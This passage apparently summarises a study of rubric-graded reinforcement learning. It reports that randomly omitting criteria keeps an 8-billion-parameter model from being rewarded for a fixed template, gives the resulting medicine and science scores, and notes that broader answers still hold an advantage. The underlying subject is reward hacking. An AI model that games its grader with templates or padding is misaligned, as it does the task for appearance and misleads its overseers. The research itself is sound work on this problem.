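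Their remedy randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that no template is rewarded every time. With about half the criteria left out, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science late in training, according to the stronger grader. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Leaving out criteria at random doesn't change the average balance between points for adding content and penalties for errors, so broader answers still have an advantage.
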